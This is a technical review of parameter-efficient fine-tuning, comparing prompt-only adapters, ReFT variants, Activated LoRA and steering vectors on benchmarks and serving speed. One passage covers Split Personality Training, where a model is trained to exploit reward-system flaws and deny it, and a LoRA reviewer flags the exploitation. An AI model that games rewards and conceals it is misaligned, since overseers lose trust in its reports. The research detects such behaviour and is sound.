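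Lanpouthakoun and colleagues tried to improve a prompt-only adapter with on-policy distillation, in which the prompt-only model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities of an all-position teacher. With a 1-billion-parameter base model, this lowered the Tülu-3 loss only from 1.106 to 1.096 at best, while the teacher's loss was 0.901. Ordinary supervised training brought a rank-1 prompt-only LoRA to 0.927 on the same model, so the distillation must have failed for some reason other than the adapter being limited to the prompt.

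A higher loss doesn't have to mean worse answers. The team also scored the trained models on IFEval (instructions whose fulfilment a program can check), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and GSM8K. Llama-3.1-8B Instruct averages 71.3 on the three before any further training. After training on Tülu-3 with a rank-16 LoRA, the all-position version averaged 60.0 and the prompt-only version 67.8, at the same learning rate. Most of the difference came from GSM8K, where the scores were 53.4 and 72.5. Both adapters made an already well-trained model worse, and the prompt-only one did less harm. (Lanpouthakoun and colleagues write that fine-tuning "hardly changes" the scores of these models, which is difficult to square with a fall of 11 points.)

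### Why p = 0.083 doesn't show equality

The main comparison starts from base models, which have more to learn from Tülu-3. The table shows, in points, the prompt-only average minus the all-position average on the same three tests.

| Adapter and rank | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DiReFT, 1 | −2.53 | +2.44 |
| DiReFT, 4 | +0.18 | −2.42 |
| DiReFT, 16 | +0.27 | −3.43 |
| DiReFT, 64 | −0.64 | −1.65 |
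| LoRA, 1 | −1.10 | −3.12 |
| LoRA, 4 | +0.32 | −1.31 |
| LoRA, 16 | +0.74 | −2.25 |
| LoRA, 64 | +0.18 | −0.12 |
| Mean | −0.32 | −1.48 |

Lanpouthakoun and colleagues ran a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on all 16 differences, ranking them by size, ignoring sign, to see whether the negative ones held more than their share of the high ranks. The p-value was 0.083, meaning that if the position set made no difference, results at least this lopsided would occur about one time in twelve. This is above the usual threshold of one in twenty, and the team concludes that prompt-only adapters match all-position ones on these tests.

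That conclusion goes too far. A p-value above 0.05 means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may be just as compatible with a real loss. A paired t-test on the same 16 numbers gives p ≈ 0.04, with a 95 per cent interval for the mean difference from about −1.8 points to just below zero, so whether the result is significant depends on the choice of test. Both tests also assume that the 16 comparisons are independent, although they share two base models and one training set. To show equality, you would have to fix in advance the largest loss that is too small to matter, say one point, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. This interval doesn't, because it extends to a loss of about 1.8 points.

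Pooling the two models also hides a difference between them. The small model averaged 10.9 before training and 14 to 20 afterwards, against 39.6 for the official Instruct version, and its MMLU scores stayed near the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Training improved it so little that restricting the adapter to the prompt could not lower its scores much. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 13.9 to around 50, and its prompt-only adapter scored lower in seven of the eight comparisons. The Wilcoxon test on those eight alone gives p ≈ 0.11, because with so few pairs a single large exception is enough to keep the result from reaching significance.

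The team also tested each of the 16 comparisons separately, using the individual questions, which provide much more data. Nine of the differences are significant on that test, and eight of those favour the all-position adapter.

The result for rank-64 prompt-only DiReFT on the larger model is doubtful, because its average is 50.6 in the main results but an appendix lists scores of 7.6, 0.0 and 1.8 for what looks like the same adapter. In the other comparisons, restricting the adapter to the prompt seems to lose one or two points of a gain of about 35 on the 8B model.

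### Reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Lanpouthakoun and colleagues used GRPO with four sampled answers per question and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model and Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, on MATH (a harder set of math problems) and on short programming tasks, using HumanEval to test programming. Running LoRA and DiReFT at ranks 1, 8 and 32 on each model and task gave 36 comparisons. Prompt-only adapters scored 2.04 points lower on average, and this time the difference was significant (p = 0.014).

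The average depends a good deal on which training runs are included. In the table, the first column of differences uses the paper's main results, and the second uses each adapter's best run from either the main results or the appendix.

| Test | Model | Prompt-only lower in | Mean difference, main results | Mean difference, best runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama | 4 of 6 | −2.0 | −7.8 |
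| GSM8K | Qwen | 6 of 6 | −4.5 | −4.6 |
| MATH | Llama | 5 of 6 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| MATH | Qwen | 3 of 6 | −3.1 | +0.4 |
| HumanEval | Llama | 3 of 6 | +1.1 | −4.0 |
| HumanEval | Qwen | 3 of 6 | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The three largest leads for prompt-only adapters, of 9 to 13 points, all come from Llama runs for which the appendix lists a much better all-position run at another learning rate. For example, the rank-8 all-position LoRA scores 53.5 on GSM8K in the main results but 73.3 in the appendix, which puts the prompt-only version 11.1 points behind instead of 8.8 ahead. If the best run is used for every adapter, prompt-only adapters trail by about 3.2 points on average instead of 2.0. That figure may overstate the loss, because the team often tried more learning rates for the all-position adapters, and picking the best test score favours adapters with more attempts.

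The loss is largest on GSM8K by either measure. Even so, prompt-only adapters raised Llama's accuracy there from 24.8 per cent to between 59 and 64 in the main results. The gap appears under supervised training as well as reinforcement learning. With supervised training on the same GSM8K problems at rank 8, prompt-only LoRA scored 56.1, against 60.8 without that restriction, and prompt-only DiReFT scored 47.7, against 57.2. Lanpouthakoun and colleagues have no clear explanation for the gap.

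The paper describes the two position sets as near parity on MATH, but the Llama results are weak evidence that restricting the adapter to the prompt loses little. The untrained model scored 17.14, and ten of the twelve trained scores in the main results are lower. If neither version has learned the task, similar scores can't show what the restriction loses. In the appendix's more informative results, DiReFT reached about 23 per cent at ranks 8 and 32 whether or not it acted on the answer. LoRA reached 19 and 21 per cent at ranks 1 and 32 when it acted at every position, but every prompt-only LoRA scored below the untrained model.

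For Qwen, the text does not match the main results. According to the text, all six prompt-only MATH scores are within 2.08 points of their all-position counterparts, and four are higher. In the main results, the differences range from −10.28 to +1.32 points, and only three favour the prompt-only version. The best runs in the appendix nearly match the text, so the sentence may be based on a different set of runs.

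An adapter that acts only on the prompt keeps most of the gain from reinforcement learning, and *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* offers a possible reason. In its experiments, training affects only the first few tokens of each solution, 32 for example, and the original model writes the rest. Accuracy on mathematics still rises significantly, which suggests that reinforcement learning helps partly by making a good opening strategy more likely. A prompt-only adapter directly affects the first word of the answer, so it is well placed to change the opening. Nobody has checked whether the prompt-only adapters in these runs work this way.

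### What the restriction saves

The reason to accept such losses is that serving is faster when many users each have their own adapter. At each decoding step, a server generates one token for every request in a batch and reads the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch. If every request has a different adapter that also acts on generated tokens, the server must read all those adapters at every step too.

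Lanpouthakoun and colleagues estimate how well a LoRA uses the hardware. Multiplying *b* token vectors of length *d* by the matrix *A* takes 2*bdr* arithmetic operations and moves 2(*bd* + *dr* + *br*) bytes, at two bytes per number. The number of operations per byte is therefore

1 / (1/*r* + 1/*b* + 1/*d*)

An H100, a common data-centre processor, needs about 295 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. At rank 16, the adapter step performs fewer than 16 operations per byte however many tokens the server processes together, so memory bandwidth limits it in prefill as well. The step happens less often in prefill, because the server can read an adapter once for a whole prompt but has to read it about 1,000 times to write 1,000 tokens.

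The team measured the effect in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. They assigned each request one of 512 adapters at random and compared the tokens processed per second with vLLM's ordinary LoRA.

| Model | Prompt-only LoRA | Prompt-only DiReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.63× | 2.39× |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.83× | 2.21× |
| Llama-3.1-70B, four H100s | 1.87× | 1.9× |

The LoRAs had rank 1 and DiReFT had rank 8. All of them had random weights, since only speed mattered. The first column is the better measure of how the choice of positions affects speed, because DiReFT also makes fewer changes per layer than LoRA.

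The simulated requests have a median prompt of 17 tokens and answers of about 1,000 tokens on average, so nearly all the work is decoding, which suits prompt-only adapters very well. A service that takes in long documents and returns short answers would gain less from them.

Memory traffic also seems too small to explain the whole speed-up. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 5 MB. Thirty-two of them, the largest number in a batch, take up about 1 per cent as much memory as the model's 16 GB of weights, or 8 per cent if the software pads each to rank 8. With 32 adapters already loaded in the processor's memory, prompt-only DiReFT was still 1.93 times as fast as LoRA. The fixed time needed to start many small operations in every layer probably accounts for much of the rest.

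*Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) supports this with a comparison of LoRA and a soft prompt, a set of trained vectors that the model reads before the input. The soft prompt's advantage was largest with a single request in progress, when there was only one adapter to read. Its throughput was then 4.12 times LoRA's, compared with 2.40 times at 32 simultaneous requests. At every load tested, it stayed within 1.5 per cent of the unadapted model's throughput. Methods of this kind lengthen the cache, so Lanpouthakoun and colleagues had expected them to be slower than prompt-only adapters, but the 1.5 per cent gap suggests that any such slowdown is small.

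Moving adapters in and out of the processor's memory also slows serving. In *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026), a server with room for only a few adapters at a time handled 98 requests per second with 128 ordinary LoRAs and 43 with 512. A 16-fold reduction in the size of the part that has to move raised the rate with 512 adapters to 54. A service can combine this kind of compression with adapters that act only on the prompt.

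A less drastic option is to drop the adapter partway through the answer. *LoRazor* (2026) keeps each LoRA on throughout prefill and into decode, then releases it at a point that depends on the request. The adapter still acts on the early answer tokens, and the server doesn't have to run it for the rest.

None of this matters if everyone uses the same adapter, because the operator can then merge an ordinary LoRA into the weights. A prompt-only adapter is less convenient here because the model uses the changed weights for the prompt and the original ones for the answer. The operator would have to store both sets or run the adapter unmerged during prefill.

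### Adapters that leave the context alone

Like ordinary LoRA, prompt-only adapters change the prompt's keys and values, so two users with different adapters can't share the cache for the same document. Switching adapters mid-conversation also means reprocessing the whole conversation.

Activated LoRA, the method of Greenewald and colleagues, acts only from a short invocation sequence onwards, so it can reuse the cache that the base model built for earlier tokens. Suppose a model has answered a question in a conversation of 10,000 tokens, and five adapters then check the answer for different faults. With ordinary LoRA, each adapter has to process all 10,000 tokens and store its own cache. With Activated LoRA, all five use the base model's cache, and each processes only a few new tokens. In tests on seven models of up to 14 billion parameters, the checking step ran two to seven times as fast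 with a 250-token prompt, and more than 20 times as fast for most models with the longest prompts.

A prompt-only adapter can change the prompt's keys and values but not how later tokens query them. An activated adapter has nearly the opposite restriction, since it can change the queries of later tokens but has to use the keys and values that the base model computed for the context. Greenewald and colleagues think this is why an activated adapter sometimes needs a higher rank. An ordinary LoRA can compress the relevant information into a few directions of the context's keys and values, where it is easy to retrieve with the adapted queries. The invocation sequence helps because it gives the activated adapter a few extra tokens to collect information before the answer starts.

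Ordinary LoRA and the prompt-only version were both trained on seven randomly chosen tasks with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with the rank and learning rate chosen separately for each. The median difference in accuracy was zero, and the mean difference was 0.6 points in favour of ordinary LoRA (p = 0.8).

As with the prompt-only tests, a high p-value isn't evidence that the two methods perform equally, and these results are much noisier. Individual differences run from −51 to +37 points, and two of the tasks have fewer than 20 test questions each. A 95 per cent interval for the mean difference runs from roughly 6 points in LoRA's favour to 5 in Activated LoRA's. The kind of task may also matter. Activated LoRA averaged 3.1 points better on the multiple-choice tasks and 5.4 points worse on the free-form ones, though most of that deficit comes from one task, rewriting Hindi sentences.

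The second set of tests is more informative because it uses the kind of checking task the method is meant for. All the adapters ran on the same 8-billion-parameter Granite model from IBM.

| Job | Measure | LoRA | Activated LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the certainty of an answer, 0 to 9 | Mean error (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Decide if documents answer a question, SQuADRun | Weighted F1 | 77.4 | 82.2 |
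| Decide if documents answer a question, MT-RAG | Weighted F1 | 86.1 | 86.2 |
| Rewrite a query for a search | Share of relevant passages in top five results | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Detect attempts to get round a model's safeguards | Accuracy | 0.943 | 0.925 |

The scores are mostly close. Greenewald and colleagues see very little difference on the last job, but its accuracy figure doesn't show that the rate of missed attacks rises by about a third, from 10.2 to 13.7 per cent.

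*Split Personality Training* found a larger loss from a similar mask. Its base model is a 70-billion-parameter Llama that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward system and to deny doing so. A LoRA switches on after the model's answer to produce a review that flags any exploitation. In one version, the mask keeps the LoRA off for everything before the review, so the LoRA works from the exact activations the model produced without it. In the other, the model reprocesses the whole conversation with the LoRA on.

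The researchers thought either version might do better. Unaltered activations should make for a more accurate report, but a LoRA that also acts on the earlier tokens can learn to amplify signs of misbehaviour there, which the review can then pick up. Without the mask, the reviewer was right 96.0 per cent of the time, averaged over clean and exploitative answers. With it, accuracy fell to 84.8 or 87.3 per cent, depending on the training data. The two masked reviewers also made different kinds of error. The first missed 22 per cent of the exploitative answers, while the second wrongly flagged 22 per cent of the clean ones. Each version was trained only once, so part of the gap could be chance.

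That loss fits Greenewald and colleagues' explanation for higher ranks. The model had been trained to conceal what the reviewer is looking for, so that information may be harder to find in an unmodified cache than, say, whether a document answers a question.

Switching off an adapter at some positions after training can have a different effect from training it with those positions masked. *LoRazor* tests a LoRA that is off throughout prefill and on throughout the answer. Accuracy fell substantially more than in many settings that switched the adapter off during decode. Activated LoRA is trained with nearly the same positions masked, and it shows little loss in most of its tests. The most likely reason is that an adapter trained on every token comes to depend on the changes it makes at prompt positions, while one trained with the mask is trained to work without them.

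## Why do prompt edits fall short on step-by-step reasoning?

LoReFT beat LoRA on commonsense questions but did much worse on the GSM8K word problems. *ReFT* attributes this to the task's difficulty and the length of the answers, since "greater length necessarily reduces the effect of the intervention". If length is the cause, the edit should work for the first steps of a solution and weaken in later ones. *ReFT* doesn't test this, and two studies from 2025 propose other causes.

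### Does a long answer dilute the edit?

A prompt's influence shrinks as the text after it grows. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) followed two different prompts with the same human-written passage and measured how far apart the model's activations remained. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as 1/*t*ᵅ, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt and α is between 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, the difference after 128 tokens is a quarter to a third of what it was after 16. Xiang also raised the attention scores of the prompt tokens to offset their falling share of attention. In models early in training, this stopped the decay, which is good evidence that the dilution of attention causes it.

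A ReFT edit may not fade at the same rate. Xiang's passages were Wikipedia text unrelated to the prompts, whereas the solution to a word problem repeatedly refers back to the question. Training can also make the edit large enough to still have an effect after some decay. And because both prompts had the same continuation, Xiang's measurement excludes any effect a prompt has on later tokens by changing the words written before them.

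Results on other tasks suggest that output length isn't the main cause. LoReFT followed instructions well, and *ReFT* concludes from this that the method can succeed at long-form text. The prompt-only LoRA of Lanpouthakoun and colleagues kept control of an answer's length over thousands of words. They also found no gap on MATH like the one on GSM8K, even though MATH solutions are usually longer, but their MATH runs are weak evidence.

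LoReFT may also have been hard to train because it disturbs the model before training begins, as the original DiReFT does. When Lanpouthakoun and colleagues applied LoReFT to every token, raising the rank didn't reliably lower the loss until they corrected the starting values and the scaling. But this can't be the whole explanation, because LoReFT outperformed the other methods in the commonsense runs in *ReFT* despite the same initial disturbance.

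### When the base model finishes the solution

Liang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that models trained with ReFT start their solutions badly. They had a ReFT-trained model write the opening of a solution to each of 100 GSM8K problems, then had the base model finish each solution ten times. The table shows the percentage of correct answers they reported.

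| Tokens written by the ReFT-trained model | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.4 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 48.4 | 68.0 |
| 4 | 51.2 | 66.0 |
| 8 | 49.9 | 65.0 |
| 16 | 48.9 | 68.0 |
| 32 | 45.7 | 62.0 |
| 64 | 38.3 | 43.0 |

Longer ReFT openings clearly lower accuracy, but the timing of the loss doesn't fit a bad initial plan very well. A 16-token opening lowers accuracy by about 5 points. Extending it to 64 tokens lowers accuracy by another 11 points with Llama and 25 with Qwen, and by then a GSM8K solution is usually well into its calculations. Steadily accumulating errors would explain this pattern at least as well. Some of the loss may also come from switching models, since the base model has to continue a solution in a style it wouldn't normally produce. Having the ReFT-trained model finish solutions that the base model began would help separate these possibilities.

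A bigger problem with using this test to explain LoReFT's scores is that the ReFT method Liang and colleagues tested is RED, which rescales the activation and adds a learned vector at every token. Its failures therefore can't be the result of editing only the prompt.

Other studies support the idea that a few tokens can decide whether a solution succeeds. In *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization*, improving only the opening of the solution raised accuracy. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) swaps tokens between a base model and its reinforcement-trained version during generation. A small number of tokens from the trained model raises the base model to the trained model's accuracy, and putting a similar number of base-model tokens into the trained model's output removes the gain. But the effect grows gradually as the swaps continue along the solution, so the important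 tokens aren't all at the start.

### Do the edits distort numbers?

Liang and colleagues' second explanation is that edits may disturb the model's arithmetic. They trained a linear probe to predict a number's value, on a logarithmic scale, from Llama-3-8B's activations, and its predictions correlated almost perfectly with the true values. If the probe computes *N* · *h* + *d*, adding a vector *b* to the activation *h* shifts its output by *N* · *b*. An edit with a component along *N* might therefore make the model work with a slightly wrong number.

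To test how much distortion matters, they pushed activations along this direction while the model added four-digit numbers. At a strength of 0.04, which more than 1,000 of the trained edit vectors exceeded, the model made more than 5 errors per 1,000 sums. However, at 5 errors per 1,000, a solution with eight such sums would go wrong only about 4 per cent of the time, so the finding explains a large loss only if many edits are far above 0.04.

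A second probe, trained to tell whether a statement matches the numbers in the question, gives mixed results. Liang and colleagues write that ReFT scores below the base model, but in their layer-by-layer figures it scores higher in 16 of the 32 layers and lower in 14. It scores lower in all of the last eight layers, where the distortion may matter most.

### BREP's three changes

Their remedy, Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning (BREP), keeps RED's form of edit but changes three things.

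1. Training uses only the first 64 tokens of each worked solution.
2. The edit is active only for the first eight tokens of the model's answer.
3. A controller compares the average length of the added vectors with a target. It multiplies the training loss by a weight that rises when the vectors are too short and falls when they are too long.

Liang and colleagues trained each method on 5,000 examples and compared it with the untrained model. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems.

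| Model | Untrained | LoRA | RED | LoReFT | BREP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 80.0 / 40.4 | 81.1 / 39.3 | 73.8 / 41.5 | 78.8 / 37.0 | 82.8 / 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 87.3 / 59.8 | 87.9 / 43.7 | 82.9 / 58.1 | 84.1 / 42.6 | 91.6 / 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B Instruct | 95.4 / 81.2 | 96.4 / 80.8 | 95.7 / 78.2 | 93.6 / 78.8 | 96.9 / 82.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.1 / 82.0 | 95.1 / 81.8 | 87.9 / 54.2 | 87.1 / 72.4 | 95.3 / 82.6 |
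| Qwen3-14B | 96.5 / 84.2 | 96.6 / 84.4 | 93.5 / 63.2 | 88.5 / 73.0 | 96.8 / 84.6 |

BREP beats LoRA in all ten comparisons, but five of those leads are under one point, and a 0.2-point lead on MATH500 amounts to one problem. The gains over the untrained model are convincing only for the two Llama models. With Qwen3, BREP's main benefit is avoiding the damage that RED and LoReFT cause.

The errors on Llama-3-8B suggest that BREP helps more with numbers than with reasoning. Liang and colleagues sorted 114 wrong answers from the ReFT-trained model into 62 with faulty reasoning and 52 with numerical mistakes, such as a wrong calculation or a misremembered quantity. With BREP, there were 52 with faulty reasoning and 29 with numerical mistakes, so numerical mistakes account for 23 of the 33 errors it removed. They don't give this breakdown for the untrained model, so it isn't clear how many of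 these errors the ReFT edit caused.

Ablations remove one change at a time. (The second model carries the label Qwen3-8B, but its full-method scores match those of Qwen2.5-Math in the main results.)

| Version | Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3-8B, MATH500 | Second model, GSM8K | Second model, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BREP | 82.8 | 42.7 | 96.9 | 82.0 |
| Trained on whole solutions | 81.0 | 40.2 | 95.5 | 79.4 |
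| No control of vector length | 80.0 | 39.4 | 94.9 | 79.8 |
| Edit active throughout the answer | 80.4 | 37.6 | 95.1 | 81.6 |

Each change adds between 2 and 3 points on average. The last row tests the choice of positions. On GSM8K with Llama, BREP scored 9.0 points more than RED, and the version that edits the whole answer scored 6.6 points more than RED, so most of the improvement there came from the training data and the size of the edit. On MATH500, the whole-answer version did worse than RED, and restricting the positions raised its score by 5.1 points. But that version was at a disadvantage because it trained only on the first 64 tokens of solutions and then edited answers that are often much longer. The ablation may show that an edit works best on the kind of token it trained on, not that early tokens are the best ones to edit.

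Differences of this size are also close to the noise. When Liang and colleagues varied the number of edited answer tokens from 4 to 256, accuracy ranged from 80.7 to 82.8 with no steady trend. It was 82.8 at 8 tokens, 81.0 at 16 and 82.6 at 32. The highest score is also BREP's GSM8K result in the main comparison, so they appear to have chosen the number of tokens by test accuracy.

The results suggest that smaller edits work better. Llama-3-8B did best when the added vectors had an average length of about 0.61, while RED's vectors averaged 1.07 and its score was 6.2 points below the untrained model's. Whether the controller kept the vectors short is less clear. The target length was 1 for the Llama models and 1.5 for the Qwen models, and every model ended below its target, with Qwen3-8B at only 0.14. According to the published formulas, the controller should then have been pushing for longer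 vectors. The upper limit on the loss weight may have kept them short, and so may the learning rate, which was ten times lower for the Qwen3 models than for the others.

### Choosing prompt tokens by attention

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Critical Representation Fine-tuning*, keep the edits in the prompt but question whether the first and last tokens are the right ones. Their method, Critical Representation Fine-Tuning (CRFT), uses the model's attention to pick different tokens for each prompt and layer. It has two basic rules:

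- Pick a token if it pays more than 5 per cent of its attention to itself in the layer before, on the theory that it has already gathered important information.
- Pick a token if it receives, on average, more than 5 per cent of the attention of the tokens that can see it, since a change there will spread widely.

Saliency versions of both rules multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, so a strong connection counts only if changing it would affect the prediction. CRFT edits at most 14 tokens per layer, taking the first 14 in reading order if more qualify. The edit uses LoReFT's formula at rank 8 and is trained on worked solutions with ordinary supervised learning.

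To check that the first rule finds influential tokens, Huang and colleagues added noise to the activations of the five highest-scoring tokens in each layer. LLaMA-2-7B then correctly answered only 21.1 per cent of the questions it had previously got right. When they added the same noise to the five lowest-scoring tokens instead, the model correctly answered 74.1 per cent of those questions.

Combining the rules in different ways gives 12 variants of CRFT. The table compares their GSM8K scores with those of ReFT applied to the first seven and last seven prompt tokens.

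| Model (chat or instruct version) | Untrained | ReFT, fixed positions | CRFT, mean of 12 variants | CRFT, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 14.6 | 29.0 | 31.3 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 30.9 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 40.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 64.5 | 64.7 | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.4 | 46.5 | 47.3 | 48.2 |

The advertised gain of 3.8 points on LLaMA-2-7B comes from the best variant. The average variant gained 2.3 points on that model and 0.8 to 1.6 on the others. On LLaMA-3-8B, half the variants did slightly worse than ReFT, while three gained about 6 points. A user who can't tell in advance which variant will work should therefore expect a modest benefit.

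LoRA still scores much higher than CRFT. On LLaMA-2-7B, LoRA scored 36.7 at rank 8 and 38.5 at rank 64, while the best CRFT variant scored 32.8. Choosing better prompt positions closed at most half the gap between ReFT and LoRA, although Huang and colleagues call CRFT comparable to methods with far more parameters.

A control with random positions gives the best evidence in either study that the choice of tokens matters. With random positions, LLaMA-2-7B averaged 26.8 over 11 seeds and never exceeded 28.1, compared with 29.0 for fixed positions and 32.1 for CRFT's attention-received rule. Editing randomly chosen tokens produced about 12 of the 17.5 points that CRFT gained over the untrained model, and choosing them by CRFT's rule added about 5. The comparison between CRFT and fixed positions is less controlled, because CRFT also trained half as many parameters at the same rank.

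It isn't certain why the chosen tokens work better. If attention were spread evenly, the token at position *t* would direct 1/*t* of its attention to itself, so the first 19 tokens would all pass the self-attention rule's 5 per cent threshold. Taking the first 14 that pass could then be close to editing the start of the prompt. When Huang and colleagues picked at random among the tokens that passed, accuracy fell from 29.6 to 23.1, below every run with completely random positions, so passing the threshold can't be enough on its own.

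More positions didn't keep helping either. Under the same rule, accuracy was 29.6 with 14 tokens, 30.3 with 20 and 27.7 with 30.

CRFT's gains are compatible with dilution, since an edit at a token that receives a lot of attention should lose less influence as the answer grows. If dilution explains the gains, the attention-received rule should do better than the self-attention rule. It did on LLaMA-2-7B (about 32 against 30), but on LLaMA-3-8B the self-attention rule scored 3 to 6 points higher.

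### Why BREP and prompt-only LoRA seem to disagree

In BREP's ablation, editing fewer answer tokens helped, but in the supervised GSM8K runs of Lanpouthakoun and colleagues, leaving the answer unedited lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The starting models probably explain much of the difference. BREP's models already solved at least 80 per cent of GSM8K, so they had little to learn from 5,000 more examples, and a large edit could easily do harm. The Llama base model in the other experiment started at 24.8 per cent, so it had much more room to improve.

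LoReFT's original shortfall is closer to the second case, because LLaMA-1 was a weak reasoner and LoReFT taught it less than LoRA did. BREP's explanation, that errors accumulate, doesn't fit an edit made only to the prompt. Yet in Liang and colleagues' own tests, LoReFT hurt average performance on the three easier benchmarks more than RED did for all five models.

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, models with one constant vector per layer, applied at every token, matched fully reinforcement-trained models on mathematics. So editing activations isn't in itself the obstacle to step-by-step reasoning, and a constant edit at every answer token need not ruin a model's arithmetic.

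LoReFT more likely falls short because it can't act directly on the answer tokens, where the model carries out most of the steps. In the dilution explanation, by contrast, the edit starts out strong enough and then fades. Counting errors at each step could distinguish the two, since LoReFT's disadvantage should grow from one step to the next if the edit fades, but stay about the same if the problem is a lack of direct access.

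## How much of what fine-tuning does can a constant vector reproduce?

Full fine-tuning changes what the model computes at every token, so a steering vector added at every prompt and answer token acts at the same positions. Using a vector in every layer also removes the choice of layers as a difference. The two methods still differ because a vector adds a constant, which is equivalent to changing a bias, while full fine-tuning also changes weight matrices, whose effect depends on the input. The vectors have far fewer parameters too, so a fair test also needs an input-dependent adapter with as many parameters as the vectors.

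### One vector per layer for mathematics

In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Viacheslav Sinii and colleagues at T-Tech froze four models and trained one vector for each layer's output. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama, this means 32 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or about 0.0016 per cent of the model's parameter count. They trained the vectors by reinforcement learning, rewarding each solution that gave the correct answer inside a box. They also trained a rank-4 LoRA and the full set of weights in the same way.

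Each cell in the table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on GSM8K, then accuracy on MATH after training on MATH.

| Model | Untrained | Full fine-tuning | One vector per layer | Rank-4 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 / 1.5 | 78.9 / 44.5 | 73.8 / 51.4 | 76.5 / 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 / 28.7 | 86.5 / 70.4 | 79.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 / 0.8 | 76.5 / 27.4 | 70.4 / 22.1 | 74.2 / 24.3 |
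| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 66.0 / 32.5 | 87.2 / 52.4 | 87.2 / 50.8 | 85.4 / 50.4 |

In seven of the eight cases, the vectors produced between 80 and 100 per cent of the gain from full fine-tuning. In the eighth, Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, both the vectors and LoRA beat full fine-tuning. The full fine-tuning run may have gone badly, since the team tried only a narrow range of training settings. LoRA, a larger adapter whose effect depends on the input, beat the vectors by 2 to 6 points on the three models without instruction tuning and did slightly worse on the fourth.

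The size of the gains is a poor guide to how much mathematics the models learned. Two of the models started near zero, probably because an untrained base model rarely puts its answer in a box. Learning to box answers would account for part of the improvement.

The team later switched to another set of training problems and six harder tests. *Think small*, a poster on this work by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, lists average scores for seven models. On each model, the vectors and full fine-tuning score within about 2.4 points of each other.

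*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller results for two models. The table shows average accuracy on the six tests.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, tokens sampled at random from the model's probabilities | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Untrained, always taking the most probable token | 24.8 | 21.5 |
| One vector per layer, sampled | 42.9 | 25.8 |
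| Full fine-tuning, sampled | 43.8 | 26.4 |

The vectors reproduce about 96 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, measured against sampling from the untrained model. But always taking the untrained model's most probable token gets a third of that gain for Qwen and two thirds for Llama. Much of what reinforcement learning does for Llama here is make its choice of tokens less random, and it isn't surprising that a small change can do that.

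### What the mathematics vectors do

To find out how the vectors work, Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector in one layer at a time. A vector in the last layer is the easiest to understand because no later layer processes it. Leaving normalisation aside, it adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the context. The effect on the token's probability still depends on the context, because it depends on how likely the token already was. Adding 2 to the score raises a probability of 30 per cent to 76 per cent, but raises one of 0.1 per cent to only 0.7 per cent.

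In Qwen, the last-layer vector produced about half the gain from full fine-tuning. Its largest effect was to make the model start its answer with "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt raised the untrained model's accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Most of the vector's benefit therefore comes from changing the first token of the answer, although it acts at every token. In Llama, the vector made "Step" more likely, and the effect was weaker. When the model always chose the most probable token, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector, perhaps because the vector also disturbs later tokens.

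A vector one layer earlier can act through the last layer's attention and MLP, and in Qwen it works almost entirely through the MLP. Part of its effect did pass through the values of one attention head, but there it amounts to a constant. If every value vector *v*ⱼ moves by the same *δ*, and the attention weights *w*ⱼ sum to one, the head's output becomes

Σ *w*ⱼ(*v*ⱼ + *δ*) = Σ *w*ⱼ*v*ⱼ + *δ*

whatever the model attends to. A vector trained to act after the attention step did just as well.

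Vectors in earlier layers are harder to trace. In the layer after the edit, the change is nearly the same at every token, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its average. As it passes through more of the frozen layers, the change comes to depend on the input and varies more from token to token, though the similarity stays above 0.3.

The vectors also work in some related models. Vectors trained on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the Instruct version 94 per cent of the improvement it got from its own vectors. Most other transfers kept less, and vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct worse. The successful transfers are evidence that the vectors use directions that existed before the training.

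### Thirteen parameters

How small can a trained change be? Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, replace a weight matrix *W* with

*W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ

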